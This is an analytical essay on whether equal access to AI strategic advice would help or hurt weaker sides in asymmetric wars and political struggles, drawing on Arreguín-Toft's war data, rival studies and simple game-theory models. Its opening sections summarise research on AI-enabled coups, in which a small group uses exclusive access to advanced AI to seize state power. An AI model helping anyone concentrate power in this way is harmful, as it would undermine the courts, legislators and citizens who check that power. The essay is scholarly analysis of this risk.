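# Does Equal Access to AI Strategic Advice Remove the Underdog's Advantage of Cleverness?

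## The question and its three possible answers

In an asymmetric conflict, one side has far more material resources than the other, as when a great power fights a colony or a government faces a protest movement. The side with more soldiers and money usually wins, but the weaker side sometimes wins partly through cleverness, by choosing a better plan or exploiting an opponent that cannot change its own. AI systems already give strategic advice, and some researchers expect them to become better at it than any human. If both sides can consult such a system, the weaker side may lose its only advantage, or it may gain a good strategy that it would otherwise have lacked.

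The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, introduced the older, human version of the problem with a boxing match. Muhammad Ali fought George Foreman, the hardest hitter of his generation, in Kinshasa on October 30, 1974. Ali was quicker, and Foreman had prepared for that by sparring with nimble partners. But in the second round Ali leaned back on the ropes, taunted Foreman, and let him punch. The elastic ropes absorbed much of the force, and by the fifth round Foreman had exhausted himself. Ali ended the fight by knocking him down in the eighth.

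Foreman had the stronger punch but lost because he had trained for a different fight. If both men had had excellent advisers, the outcome would have been hard to predict. Foreman's adviser might have told him by the third round to stop punching, because Ali wanted him to. Ali's adviser might have had another trick ready. Or Foreman, who had lost his temper by then, might have ignored any advice. Boxing is also an imperfect comparison for war because it matches one heavyweight against another, while one army can greatly outnumber the other, and Ali's use of the ropes would not have overcome a large disadvantage in numbers.

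### Where the question comes from

The question grew out of a worry about coups. In 2025 Forethought, a research institute that studies the consequences of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups*. In it, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. One danger they described is exclusive access, in which a few company executives or officials might have AI that surpasses the best humans at strategic planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, while nobody else has anything comparable. They expected access to narrow because rising costs would leave fewer companies able to build the best systems, and fewer people inside those companies would be allowed to use them without restriction.

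In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson explained why a monopoly on strategic advice would matter. A head of state who wants to remove the checks on executive power must outmanoeuvre courts, legislators and rivals in a contest that can go either way for years. A ruler who has a powerful AI adviser and can deny the opposition a similar one gains a large advantage in that contest. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why other people would not use AI to stop the plot. Davidson agreed that exclusive access blocks this defence.

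The proposed remedy is therefore to share access, and Forethought would vary how widely by type of capability. It recommends that military research capabilities be limited to a small group and overseen by several government bodies. Strategic capabilities should go to the public where possible. Where that is too risky, developers should still give them to their own employees and board members, auditors, representatives of all political parties and foreign governments, and the outsiders among them should get the same level of access as the head of state. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said she still favoured giving several branches of government the best systems.

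The case for sharing AI strategic advice is persuasive when the alternative is a monopoly. If the government already has a superb adviser, an opposition party is plainly better off having one too. The benefit is much less obvious in comparison with the world before either side had such advice. If the opposition used to survive partly because the government blundered, equal advice could leave it better off than under a government monopoly but worse off than before AI. Forethought claims that actors with equal capabilities could keep each other in check, which may be true but does not settle which of them gains. Forethought also acknowledged that it did not know how large an edge AI would have over humans in strategy, and that equal access to a model means less when one side holds most of the computing power needed to get the best out of it.

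### What the terms mean

A strong actor has far more material resources than its opponent, the weak actor. Arreguín-Toft measured a side's resources in war by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He defined a strong actor as one whose product is at least ten times its opponent's. To classify actual wars, he halved the strong side's product to allow for its commitments elsewhere, then used a threshold of five to one. In 1965, during the Vietnam War, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million under arms, and North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 under arms. Even with the American product halved, the ratio was about fifty to one.

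The labels "weak" and "strong" hold only within a given conflict. Italy in 1935 was weak compared with Germany and strong compared with Ethiopia. The formula also doesn't fit a protest movement, which has no armed forces to count. For a protest movement, weakness means having little money and no power to coerce, against an opponent with plenty of both.

Strategy is a plan for using the means one has to reach a political or military goal. Arreguín-Toft used the word only for armed force, but a strike committee or an opposition party has a strategy in the same sense. The distinction between the plan and the means matters here because an adviser can supply only the plan, although a good plan may also add to the means by winning an ally who provides money and weapons.

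Symmetric advice means that all rival sides can consult strategic advisers of the same quality. The sides may still have unequal information to give their advisers. They can also differ greatly in uptake, which means acting on the advice they receive.

### What AI advisers can do at the end of 2026

The question supposes an adviser better than any human strategist. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introductory essay to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, ranks strategic reasoning by difficulty, which helps in judging how near that is, although its subject is business. The easiest level is forecasting what happens if present trends continue. Next comes estimating the effect of a familiar action, and then of an action the organisation has never tried. The hardest is working out a new account of how a desired state of affairs could come about. AI is particularly strong at forecasting.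 It also drafts strategic options that rival those of experienced professionals, especially for new ventures. At the harder levels it finds analogies, recombines ideas and tests assumptions, while people still choose the problem and commit to the plan. The essay also predicts that organisations will hand strategy to AI first where they can most easily measure the results, even if the deepest reasoning lies elsewhere. Results are hard to measure in wars and uprisings, which are rare, take years and leave people arguing for decades about why they ended as they did. Davidson, speaking on AXRP, expected strategic planning to arrive later than coding and mathematics for a similar reason, since training in those fields can use an automatic signal of success. He did not set an upper limit on how good AI could become at strategy.

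Michael Mazarr's *AI as Strategist* (2026) came closer to the case in which both sides have AI advice. Mazarr imagined rival nations that all take their guidance from AI, and had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini play through strategy scenarios and respond to one another's moves. The few trials, which Mazarr called anecdotal evidence, suggested a fast, unrelenting exchange of moves in which even models that identified the danger of escalation could slide towards conflict. Mazarr was mainly concerned that humans would lose control of the process, which is a separate question from whether the weaker nation does better or worse.

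Strong actors already use these tools widely, though often for modest purposes. Some 1.5 million Pentagon workers use the department's platform, GenAI.mil, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). The Pentagon has since cleared an OpenAI product for unclassified work (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). According to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), NATO announced in August 2026 that its Maven Smart System was fully operational, and NATO headquarters had used it in exercises to follow events and speed up decisions.

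One reported episode looks more like strategic advice. InternetUA's *Трамп може радитись з ШІ щодо важливих політичних рішень* (2026), a Ukrainian article that relays Time and Politico, reports that President Trump asked the chatbot Grok in December 2025 how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that Maduro was an unpopular dictator and that people might welcome his capture. Some weeks later Trump ordered the operation. It is unknown whether the answer influenced his decision. Grok is a commercial product, so Trump hardly had exclusive access to this kind of advice.

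### Four ways in which cleverness can help

"Cleverness" covers several different things, and advice may affect them differently. The Vietnam War, as Arreguín-Toft tells it, has examples of four.

One way a weak side can improve its chances is through its choice of approach. Arreguín-Toft divided strategies into direct ones, which attack the enemy's capacity to fight, and indirect ones, which attack its will. He argued that the strong side tends to win when both use the same approach, because nothing then deflects its greater power, and that the weak side tends to win when the approaches differ. North Vietnam's regular units lost their pitched battles against American troops. The guerrilla war in the South, against an army that relied on heavy firepower, went much better for the communist side.

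Innovation is another. North Vietnamese units learned to close with American troops so quickly that the Americans could not call in artillery or aircraft. An AI adviser might produce many such ideas, but the opponent's adviser might foresee them. Amber Brittain-Hale and Pieter Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of "algorithmic monoculture", a loss of variety in thinking when commanders depend on shared models. If both sides get their ideas from much the same source, they may find it harder to surprise each other.

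Another factor is the opponent's rigidity, meaning a strong actor's failure to change a losing strategy, whether through habit, organisation, bad information or interest. The US Army had prepared for a land war in Europe and never fully reconciled itself to fighting guerrillas, partly because a state cannot quickly turn one kind of army into another, and partly because military organisations have traditions and interests to defend. A good adviser can point out the problem in an afternoon, but rebuilding the army takes years.

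The last is the quality of a side's own leadership. Hanoi's leaders studied their lost battles, concluded that they would keep losing such battles, and moved resources into the guerrilla campaign. The organiser and sociologist Marshall Ganz calls a leadership team's ability to devise good strategy its strategic capacity. He attributes it to the team's motivation, its knowledge and its ways of deliberating. An outside adviser can provide knowledge more easily than the other two.

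### The three answers

Under the three answers, weak actors would win less often than before, more often, or about as often once both sides have good advice. The answer may differ between guerrilla wars and election campaigns.

The case for a fall is that equal advice erases the underdog's advantage, because the strong stop making mistakes and keep their other advantages. Much of this follows from Arreguín-Toft's own theory. He held that strong actors lose when they choose the wrong strategy for their opponent, and that every strategy has an ideal counterstrategy. If an adviser reliably finds that counterstrategy for the strong side, its superior numbers should give it the advantage again. He also observed that strong actors have more material capacity to adapt after a failure, so they are better able to follow new advice. The argument is weakest in assuming that strong actors make mistakes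 because nobody has told them better. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, sees a real risk that AI will repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them with an air of objectivity. Leaders might then hold to a bad strategy with more confidence than before.

The case for a rise is that equal advice helps the weak more because they have fewer strategists to begin with. A great power employs thousands of planners and analysts and runs colleges to train more. A rebel committee or a small opposition party may depend on the judgement of five or six people, some of them in prison. The argument is good if a shortage of strategic skill is what limits weak actors' success, but other shortages may matter more. Guerrilla war, in Arreguín-Toft's account, requires a sanctuary and a population willing to supply food, information and recruits.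 Advice alone does not give a movement either one.

The remaining possibility is that equal advice changes little, because strategy was never the main factor in deciding these conflicts. Outside support or resolve may decide some of them. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that big nations lose small wars because they care less about them. Only the weak side is fighting for survival, so as the war drags on, the strong side's public or its rival elites force it to give up. Arreguín-Toft disputed this account, but he conceded that material power alone explains a majority of outcomes since 1800. His Vietnam case also counts against putting great weight on planning. He judged that American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969, yet the United States withdrew in 1973 because public opinion had turned. He replies that strategy determines how long a war lasts, and that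 a long war gives public opinion time to turn.

Davidson's remarks about coups, the subject that first raised the question, also lean this way. He told AXRP that a president whose military robots obeyed only the president would need no brilliant adviser, because the strategy would be "just quite obvious". When asked whether exclusive access to superb planning would be enough without loyal machines in the army and the government, he thought it "a lot less clear". He thought the most obvious use for the planning would be to get those machines.

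## How often the weak win, and how much strategy explains

Weak actors win more often than you would expect from their resources, and their success rate has grown. In his 2005 book, Arreguín-Toft counted 200 wars between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was far stronger. The weak side won 28.5% of them. Its share rose in every half-century, from 11.8% in 1800–49 to 20.5%, then 34.9%, then 51.2% in 1950–99. Superb advice could change a great deal if better strategy produced those victories, but it matters much less if the strong side lost interest or a neighbour gave the rebels weapons and shelter.

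### Measuring power and strategy

Arreguín-Toft took most of his cases from the Correlates of War project, a standard academic list of wars since 1816. Each averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. He based his measure of power on population and armed forces, partly because nineteenth-century figures exist for these but not for national income. The measure ignores technology, training and money, which produces some odd results. His list counts the Second Opium War, which Britain and France won against China, as a failure for the strong side, which implies that China counted as strong because of its huge population, and Britain and France as weak. Japan's defeat of China in 1895 is listed as a weak-side success for the same reason. Arreguín-Toft thought such distortions marginal.

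He also left out the few wars in which the balance of forces moved sharply towards equality during the fighting. This limits the comparison to wars that stayed unequal, but it may also exclude cases in which the weak side's strategy worked by bringing in a powerful ally.

In his scheme, each side had two strategies. A strong actor could attack directly to capture or destroy the enemy's forces, or it could use what he called barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, above all through attacks on civilians. A weak actor could defend directly, using its army to stop the attack, or wage guerrilla war, inflicting losses on the enemy while avoiding pitched battles. Barbarism and guerrilla war are the indirect strategies because they mainly target the enemy's will to fight. He assumed that the strong side attacked, although the weak side started at least eleven of the wars.

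The four possible pairings gave him four hypotheses.

| Strong actor's strategy | Weak actor's strategy | Expected winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Direct defence | Strong, quickly | Nothing offsets the larger army |
| Direct attack | Guerrilla war | Weak, slowly | The weak side gives up territory to gain time |
| Barbarism | Direct defence | Weak, slowly | Bombing and sieges take time and tend to stiffen resistance |
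| Barbarism | Guerrilla war | Strong | Guerrillas lose their shelter and the civilians who supply them |

In this theory, delay hurts the strong side because its leaders expect to win quickly and let their public expect it too. If the two sides' strategies combine to delay victory, the strong side's leaders must either escalate, which costs more, or look incompetent.

The Murid War in the Caucasus was his example of the last pairing. Russia made little progress against the Muslim mountain peoples until it cut down the forests of Chechnya. Russian heavy artillery could then reach the mountain strongholds, and resistance collapsed in 1859. He argued that such methods backfire on any state that wants lasting political control, and he did not recommend them.

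### What the figures show

Arreguín-Toft could classify the strategies in 173 wars. In the book's table, weak actors won 23.2% of the 151 same-approach conflicts and 63.6% of the 22 opposite-approach ones. In the article's version of the test, Arreguín-Toft calculated that a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Opposite-approach wars also lasted longer, averaging 4.86 years compared with 2.69 for same-approach wars, which fits the theory.

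The two sides used opposite approaches, which favours the weak, in only about one war in eight. Weak actors won 14 of those wars, and another 35 in which the match-up was against them. According to the article's case list, those 35 include the best-known victories: Indochina and Algeria against France, Vietnam against the United States, and Afghanistan against the Soviet Union.

Knowing the match-up adds little to predictions of which side wins. Always predicting a win for the strong side would have been right in 124 of the 173 wars, or 72%. Predicting a win for the weak side in the 22 opposite-approach wars raises the total to 130, or 75%. The match-up may matter greatly in wars where it favours the weak, but those have been rare.

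Arreguín-Toft also used it to explain why weak actors win more often than they once did. Opposite-approach conflicts grew from 5.9% of the total in 1800–49 to 10.1% and 16.1% in the next two half-centuries, and 22.2% in 1950–98. He argued that these conflicts became more common after the Second World War because the great powers built armies for fast armoured warfare, while weak actors from Algeria to Malaya copied Mao's guerrilla campaign in China.

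This can account for only a small part of the trend. The share of opposite-approach wars grew by about 16 percentage points, and the weak side's chance of winning is about 40 points higher in those wars. Multiplying the two gives an overall gain of roughly 7 points, compared with an actual rise of 39. Adrien Schu, who reviewed the book for a French military research institute, found that even within same-approach wars, the weak side's share of victories rose from 7% in 1800–49 to 32% in 1950–2003, so something besides the match-up was evidently helping weak actors. According to a recent essay from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, the trend has continued since 1998, but the essay offers no new count.

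### Did the strategies cause the outcomes?

The results depend a good deal on what counts as barbarism. Arreguín-Toft coded each war by examining its history, and he defined barbarism broadly to include the murder of prisoners, concentration camps, chemical weapons, deforestation and some kinds of bombing. Bombing qualified if the strong side kept accepting civilian deaths after its own damage assessments had cast considerable doubt on whether the campaign was working. A bombing campaign therefore counts as indirect partly because it is failing, which makes it unsurprising that indirect attacks on direct defenders tend to fail.

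The scheme also has no category for counterinsurgency aimed at winning over the population, which, as Schu pointed out, is neither a conventional attack nor barbarism. US marines in Vietnam tried something similar when they joined local villagers to protect one hamlet at a time. Arreguín-Toft thought this approach was militarily effective but slow. A well-advised strong actor might choose it.

In 29 of the 173 wars, one pairing of strategies followed another, and Arreguín-Toft counted only the last. The South African War of 1899–1902 therefore counts as barbarism against guerrillas. In another 10 wars, different pairings ran at the same time, and he made an overall judgement. Such judgements can be hard, as with Vietnam, which is classed as opposite-approach in a footnote to the article but as same-approach in the case list.

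The pattern became stronger when he counted each phase separately. Weak actors won 23.1% of same-approach phases and 78.4% of opposite-approach ones. But a side can win phases and still lose the war. By his account, the United States won both same-approach phases in Vietnam and lost both opposite-approach phases, as the theory predicts. One of its successes was the Phoenix programme, an assassination campaign that badly damaged the Vietcong's leadership, but the United States still lost the war. Schu concluded that each side's will to continue had decided the outcome.

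The 63.6% is uncertain because it rests on a small number of opposite-approach wars. With a conventional 95% margin of error, the gap in the weak side's success rate between the two kinds of war could be anywhere from about 19 to about 62 percentage points. About two dozen other wars, more than the number of opposite-approach wars, have no strategy code. They include the independence struggles of Tunisia, Morocco and Angola. Arreguín-Toft also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as failures for the strong side. The Tamil rebellion of 1983–90 is one of the 14 opposite-approach successes for the weak, although the Sri Lankan government destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009.

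Opposite-approach wars were also more common in the late twentieth century, when weak actors were winning more wars of every kind, but this explains only a small part of the gap in weak actors' win rates. Comparing wars only with others from the same half-century, using the article's case list, reduces the gap from about 40 percentage points to about 34. The gap also varies between periods, and there was none in 1900–49, when weak actors won two of five opposite-approach wars and ten of twenty-five same-approach wars.

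A harder problem is that weak actors don't choose their strategies at random. After its defeat at Sedan in 1870, France considered a guerrilla war against Prussia and had the terrain and popular support for one, but it surrendered because it would have lost Paris. The Boer commanders who met in 1900, after the British had taken one of their capitals, were closely divided about whether to fight on as guerrillas. They decided to because they expected the British to show restraint, which turned out to be a mistake. If weak actors tend to choose guerrilla war when they have little to lose by it, or when they expect the enemy to hold back, then some of their success comes from those circumstances. An adviser who recommended guerrilla war to weak actors in other circumstances would then get worse results.

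### Unequal stakes

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, explained why the strong side tends to care less about a small war, without assuming any great difference in skill. He compared wars that industrial powers had lost to nationalist movements since 1945, including those in Indochina, Indonesia, Algeria, Cyprus and Aden. The outside power was occupying the insurgents' homeland, and they could not invade its own, so the war was total for the insurgents but limited for the outside power. A limited war has to compete with the state's other needs for money and men.

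The strong side in these wars used only a small part of its strength. At the peak of the ground war in 1968, American troops in Vietnam made up less than 0.25% of the American population. The battle of Dien Bien Phu in 1954 involved about 3% of French forces in Indochina, but losing it left the French government unable to continue the war. In Algiers, the French army broke up the rebel FLN's network, and the FLN never regained the military initiative. But France gave up the war within four years, partly because the army's use of torture had helped turn people at home against it.

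Mack held that this political exhaustion was "not the consequence of errors of generalship", although generals might also make errors. If he was right, the most useful advice for a strong actor would be to stay out or leave early. The weak side would still need a sensible strategy, since Mack's first condition for avoiding defeat was to refuse to fight on the enemy's terms. Colonial armies had crushed opponents who met them in open battle. But this condition is fairly easy to meet, and the guerrilla leaders of the twentieth century learned how by reading Mao.

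Mack called his account "pre-theoretical" and reasoned from a handful of cases, most of them insurgent victories. Arreguín-Toft objected that relative power does not determine resolve. Britain, for example, fought hard against two tiny Boer republics because it believed that control of the Cape protected the sea route to India. He also pointed out that the stakes were just as unequal in the nineteenth century, when strong actors usually won. This second objection is more damaging because unequal stakes can explain why a strong state gives up, but not why giving up became more common.

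### Mechanised armies

One possible explanation for the weak side's growing success is the kind of army that states built. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) covers 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. It includes only rebels who used guerrilla warfare, so the weak side's approach was broadly the same throughout, yet its results improved. Great powers defeated 81% of the insurgencies they faced before the First World War and 40% afterwards. For other states, the share fell from 80% to 33%.

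Lyall and Wilson explain this by how much armies know about the local population. Nineteenth-century armies lived off the land, often brutally, which brought them into constant contact with local people. They learned who held power in a village and who was helping the rebels. Armies built around tanks and trucks bring their fuel and spare parts from home, live on large bases and have fewer infantrymen to send out on foot. They know less about the people around them, so they are more likely to punish the innocent and drive them towards the insurgents.

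To test this, they measured the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle before each of 167 wars after 1917. They allowed for outside support, foreign occupation, type of government, terrain and several other factors. Moving from the least to the most mechanised quarter of armies cut a government's expected probability of victory by 50%, with a margin of error from 7% to 89%. Foreign occupiers were 59% less likely to win than governments fighting at home. Foreign occupation had no such effect before 1918, which suggests that Mack's unequal stakes began to matter more as nationalism spread. Rough terrain made no measurable difference.

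The study criticises Arreguín-Toft's for mixing guerrilla wars with conventional ones and for comparing simple percentages. It has better controls, but it cannot fully establish causation either. After 1945, states that used more than 25 helicopters in a war won 4 of 32, while the rest won 41 of 103. Helicopters may hinder counterinsurgency, or governments may send them to wars that are already going badly.

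To examine the mechanism, Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–04. The 101st Air Assault Division had about 68 soldiers for each vehicle, while the 4th Infantry Division had ten. The 101st, with 20,000 soldiers, ran 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. A task force of 35,000 that included the 4th averaged 169 a day, and its soldiers mostly stayed in their vehicles. The officers Lyall and Wilson interviewed said that foot patrols produced far better information. Lyall and Wilson called the comparison suggestive, and it rests partly on a survey of 25 soldiers and marines.

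Newer evidence is mixed. If mechanised armies are bad at telling insurgents from bystanders, one would expect them to kill more civilians. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, used new data for 1989–2016 and found no relation between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed. Ryan Van Wie, who studied American and British units in Iraq with Jacob Walden, argued that counting vehicles is too crude, because a force's effect also depends on how commanders use it. On this view, strategy still explains some of the results, since a commander who can't redesign an army mid-campaign can still order soldiers out of their vehicles.

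### Who gets to fight a guerrilla war

The choice of approach may itself depend on power and outside backing. *International System and Technologies of Rebellion* (Kalyvas and Balcells, 2010) classifies civil wars since 1944 by the weapons and organisation of both sides. In an irregular war, lightly armed guerrillas face a regular army. In a conventional war, both sides have heavy weapons and fight along front lines. In a third type, often found where the state has collapsed, both sides are poorly armed.

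Irregular wars made up 66% of civil wars during the Cold War but only 26% of those that began after 1991. Kalyvas and Balcells attributed the change largely to the superpowers. Soviet and American aid had strengthened both governments and rebels, and Soviet support in particular had helped revolutionaries turn old-fashioned raiding into a much more durable kind of insurgency. When the aid stopped, many rebels could no longer fight that way. Kalyvas and Balcells concluded that insurgency is not a method that anyone can take up anywhere, which counts against the idea that a weak actor mainly needs to be told about it.

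Guerrilla war may not be the best way for the weaker side to win. Balcells and Kalyvas (2014), in *Does Warfare Matter?*, analysed 147 civil wars fought between 1944 and 2004 and found that governments won most of the irregular, or guerrilla, wars. Rebels had their best chance of victory in conventional wars. Guerrilla war made it easier to start and sustain a rebellion, but it did not make victory more likely.

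The two studies cover different kinds of conflict, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict Arreguín-Toft's. Many of his strong actors were foreign powers that could withdraw, which a government fighting rebels in its own country usually can't do. Rebels who fight conventionally also tend to have much larger forces, so they are less weak to begin with. A guerrilla band that bought some artillery and began fighting conventionally would probably lose.

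The finding about who wins is also the least secure part of the 2014 study. Balcells and Kalyvas described it as weaker than their other results. Their earlier working version reported that conventional wars were more likely to end in draws, and its summary did not mention rebel victories. FORRT's catalogue of attempts to reproduce published research lists a 2020 attempt to reproduce the study, *Does Warfare Matter?*, that ran into computational problems and left the result unchecked. The finding that irregular wars last a long time is better established and agrees with Arreguín-Toft's figures.

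### Outside support and sanctuary

Help from abroad is one of the factors most strongly associated with rebel success. Lyall and Wilson scored insurgents on whether they received military or economic aid and whether they could shelter in a neighbouring country. After 1917, a government facing rebels with both was 87% less likely to win than one facing rebels with neither. For wars since 1945, the figure was 68%. The margins of error on both estimates are so wide that they include falls of more than 100%, which are impossible. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction held up across all their main tests.

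Arreguín-Toft checked whether outside support could explain his result. He found that weak actors who received none were still three times as likely to win opposite-approach phases as same-approach ones. This is good evidence against the simplest rival explanation, that weak actors win because of foreign weapons and their strategy is incidental.

It does not fully separate strategy from support. He counted only help short of sending troops, and the sanctuary that guerrillas need may be in a neighbour's territory. A weak actor without a sanctuary may never be able to choose the approach that would favour it. Strategy can also produce support. If a movement persuades a neighbour to open its border, a statistical model will count the result as support, even though strategy produced it.

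### How much better strategy could change

In Arreguín-Toft's data, weak actors won about 40 percentage points more often when they took the opposite approach to their opponent's, or 34 points more often when the comparison is limited to wars in the same half-century. That gap is a reasonable ceiling on what a weak actor could gain if excellent advice led it to change its approach while its opponent carried on as before. The true effect is probably well below that, because some of the gap reflects the circumstances in which weak actors choose an opposite approach, and some comes from coding rules that favour the theory. Cutting the gap by half would leave a gain of 15 to 20 points for a weak actor that could fight either way.

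Many weak actors had no usable alternative strategy because they lacked a sanctuary or a friendly population, or had a capital city they were unwilling to lose. Others were already waging guerrilla war against an opponent that had found a brutal way to counter it. If between a quarter and a half of weak actors had a usable alternative, the weak side's average success rate across all such wars would rise by about 4 to 10 percentage points, from 28% to between 32% and 38%. The discount for circumstances and the share with a usable alternative are both guesses. The share is less certain because none of these studies recorded which options each side had and rejected.

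The estimate could also be higher, because choosing between two broad approaches is only a small part of strategy. The data don't cover when to start a war, when to accept a settlement or how to divide the enemy's supporters, and they take foreign help as given, although a good diplomat might have obtained it. They also leave out unarmed movements, whose record is a separate matter. Allowing for these omissions, better strategy might raise the weak side's chance of winning an average war by 5 to 15 percentage points, before a better-advised opponent reduces that gain.

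## Choosing an approach when both sides are well advised

If every strategy has an ideal counterstrategy, as Arreguín-Toft held, a side that can predict its opponent's plan can greatly improve its chances. A side can easily do this if it alone has a good adviser. If both sides have one, each side's best choice depends on a choice that the other has not yet made or could still change. Given past results, a strong actor also wants the two approaches to match, while a weak actor wants them to differ.

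### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is a simple game theory model of this kind of conflict. *Game Theory (Part 13)*, by the mathematician John Baez, describes the rules. Two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal them at the same time. Player A keeps both pennies if they match, and player B keeps both if they differ, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In the military version, A is the strong actor, B is the weak actor, and heads and tails represent the direct and indirect approaches.

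Neither face is the better choice in itself. If B always shows heads, A will learn to show heads too. B should then change to tails, A should follow, and so on without end. The players can avoid this cycle by using a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with set probabilities. If B tosses the penny instead of placing it, the pennies will match half the time whatever A does. If A tosses as well, neither player can do better by changing only their own method. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

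In war, a match improves the strong side's chances but does not guarantee a win, so the example uses Arreguín-Toft's win rates for same-approach and opposite-approach wars instead of pennies. The calculation below is an illustration, not one of his findings.

| Situation | How often the approaches match | Wars the weak side wins |
|---|---|---|
| Strong side always secures a match | 100% | 23.2% |
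| Historical record | 87% | 28.3% |
| Both sides mix evenly | 50% | 43.4% |
| Weak side always secures a mismatch | 0% | 63.6% |

Even mixing gives the weak side a 43.4% chance of winning, halfway between the two win rates. That chance falls if the weak side becomes predictable. If strong actors learned that weak ones chose guerrilla war 70% of the time, they could reduce it to 35.3% by always preparing for guerrillas.

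Equal advice could therefore lower the weak side's success rate by about 5 percentage points or raise it by as much as 35. The possible fall is much smaller because the two sides' approaches have usually matched already. Clever planning by strong actors probably had little to do with this. In many of the matched wars, such as the Winter War between the Soviet Union and Finland, two regular armies fought each other. According to Arreguín-Toft, neither side ever changed its strategy in 77.5% of the wars.

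### How far to trust the numbers

In the example, both sides choose freely, which real leaders often cannot do. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the emperor Haile Selassie wanted a defensive strategy that his princes and generals would not accept. They saw no glory in striking the enemy where he was weak and then running away, and they preferred to risk defeat. The emperor already had the right idea, so better advice would have helped him little.

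The example also assumes that strategy causes the whole gap between the two win rates. If strategy causes only half the gap and the historical average stays the same, the weak side wins about 26% of wars when the strong side always matches its approach, 36% when both sides mix evenly, and 46% when the weak side always gets a mismatch. Equal advice could still move the result in either direction, but by much less.

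The figures are higher throughout for recent wars. In the case list of Arreguín-Toft's 2001 article, weak actors won 12 of the 30 same-approach wars that began in 1950 or later, and 7 of the 8 opposite-approach ones. At those rates, the weak side would win 40% of wars if the strong side always matched its approach, and about 64% if both sides mixed the two approaches evenly. It actually won 50% of these wars. Eight wars are too few to estimate the opposite-approach rate with confidence.

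Another problem is that Arreguín-Toft merged his four pairings of strategies into two groups before testing them. In the example, a weak actor therefore has the same chance of winning when two regular armies meet as when guerrillas face barbarism. A moderate difference between these two pairings would barely change the weak side's overall chance of winning. Suppose it won 15% of wars between regular armies and 30% of wars between guerrillas and a strong actor using barbarism, while both kinds of mismatch stayed at 63.6%. Its best mix would shift to guerrilla war about 59% of the time, and it would win 43.7% of wars, almost exactly as before.

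A larger change in one pairing can remove both sides' reason to choose at random. Arreguín-Toft expected strong actors to lose when they bombed or besieged an opponent that was defending itself with a regular army, but he admitted that the logic "could go either way". Suppose bombing worked and the weak side won only 20% of such wars. Guerrilla war would then be its better choice whatever the strong side did. A well-advised strong actor would know this and always respond with barbarism, and the weak side would win 30% of the time.

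Jake Hartigan, a US Air Force major, reached a similar result by a different method in the 2009 master's thesis *Why the Weak Win Wars*. Hartigan ranked the four pairings from each side's point of view, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | Weak actor defends directly | Weak actor defends indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Strong actor attacks directly | Strong 4, weak 1 | Strong 2, weak 4 |
| Strong actor attacks indirectly | Strong 1, weak 2 | Strong 3, weak 3 |

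Hartigan assumed that weak actors put cost before victory, so the weak side's rankings are not simply the reverse of the strong side's. Because a regular army is expensive, weak actors prefer indirect defence whatever the strong side does. The strong side's best reply is then an indirect attack. This pairing is the game's only equilibrium in which each side makes a definite choice, and it favours the strong side.

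Hartigan used the game to explain why strong actors so often attack directly anyway. A cautious commander might compare only the worst result of each option. That result ranks 2 for a direct attack and 1 for an indirect attack, so the commander attacks directly and ends up fighting guerrillas on bad terms. Hartigan thought this reasonable for a first encounter but not for a long war. It seems doubtful even at the start, because it guards against a regular defence that a sensible weak actor would never mount. A good adviser could correct that mistake, and in this game the correction helps only the strong side.

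But the rankings are Hartigan's own judgements. The result depends on ranking an indirect attack above a direct one against guerrillas, and therefore on whether the strong side has an effective indirect way to fight them.

Both games also leave out the option of not fighting. Hartigan assumed that political leaders decide whether to fight, and that the military must then find the best way to win. A well-advised government might stay out of wars it was likely to lose. Weak actors could then win a smaller share of the wars that took place but still be better off, because fewer strong states would attack them.

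### Who moves last

Matching pennies depends on both players revealing their choices at once. If they took turns, whoever went second would always win. Armies cannot keep their approach secret for long, so a random choice protects a side only until the enemy sees it. In the military example, the weak side's success rate falls to 23.2% if the strong side can always observe and switch last, and rises to 63.6% if the weak side can. Good advisers might help both sides recognise a change equally quickly. The advantage would then go to the side that could reorganise its forces sooner.

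North Vietnam was well placed to switch approaches because it had two separate forces, one trained for regular battle and the other for guerrilla war. After losing the large battles of 1965 and 1966, it could shift its effort to the guerrilla campaign in the South without building a new army. The US Army at first responded with search-and-destroy missions, which were still direct attacks. Its shells and bombs killed many civilians and turned potential allies against it.

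The American side then tried methods that Arreguín-Toft classed as mild barbarism, including the Phoenix assassination programme and moving villagers by force into fortified hamlets. Where officials ran the hamlets properly, the relocations badly damaged the guerrillas' supply and intelligence networks. Usually, though, corrupt officials stole the money and supplies, and many of the abandoned villagers became active supporters of the Vietcong. Television pictures of weeping peasants also helped turn Americans against the war.

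Up to this point, the war resembles a slow game of matching pennies in which each side turns its coin over after losing. But the phases overlapped, and a strong actor with enough troops can use both approaches at once, so the United States never had to choose. When communist forces returned to open battle in the Tet Offensive of 1968, they suffered a disastrous defeat because the American regular army was still there to meet them. In 1969 Hanoi went back to a long defensive war and waited for American opinion to force a withdrawal.

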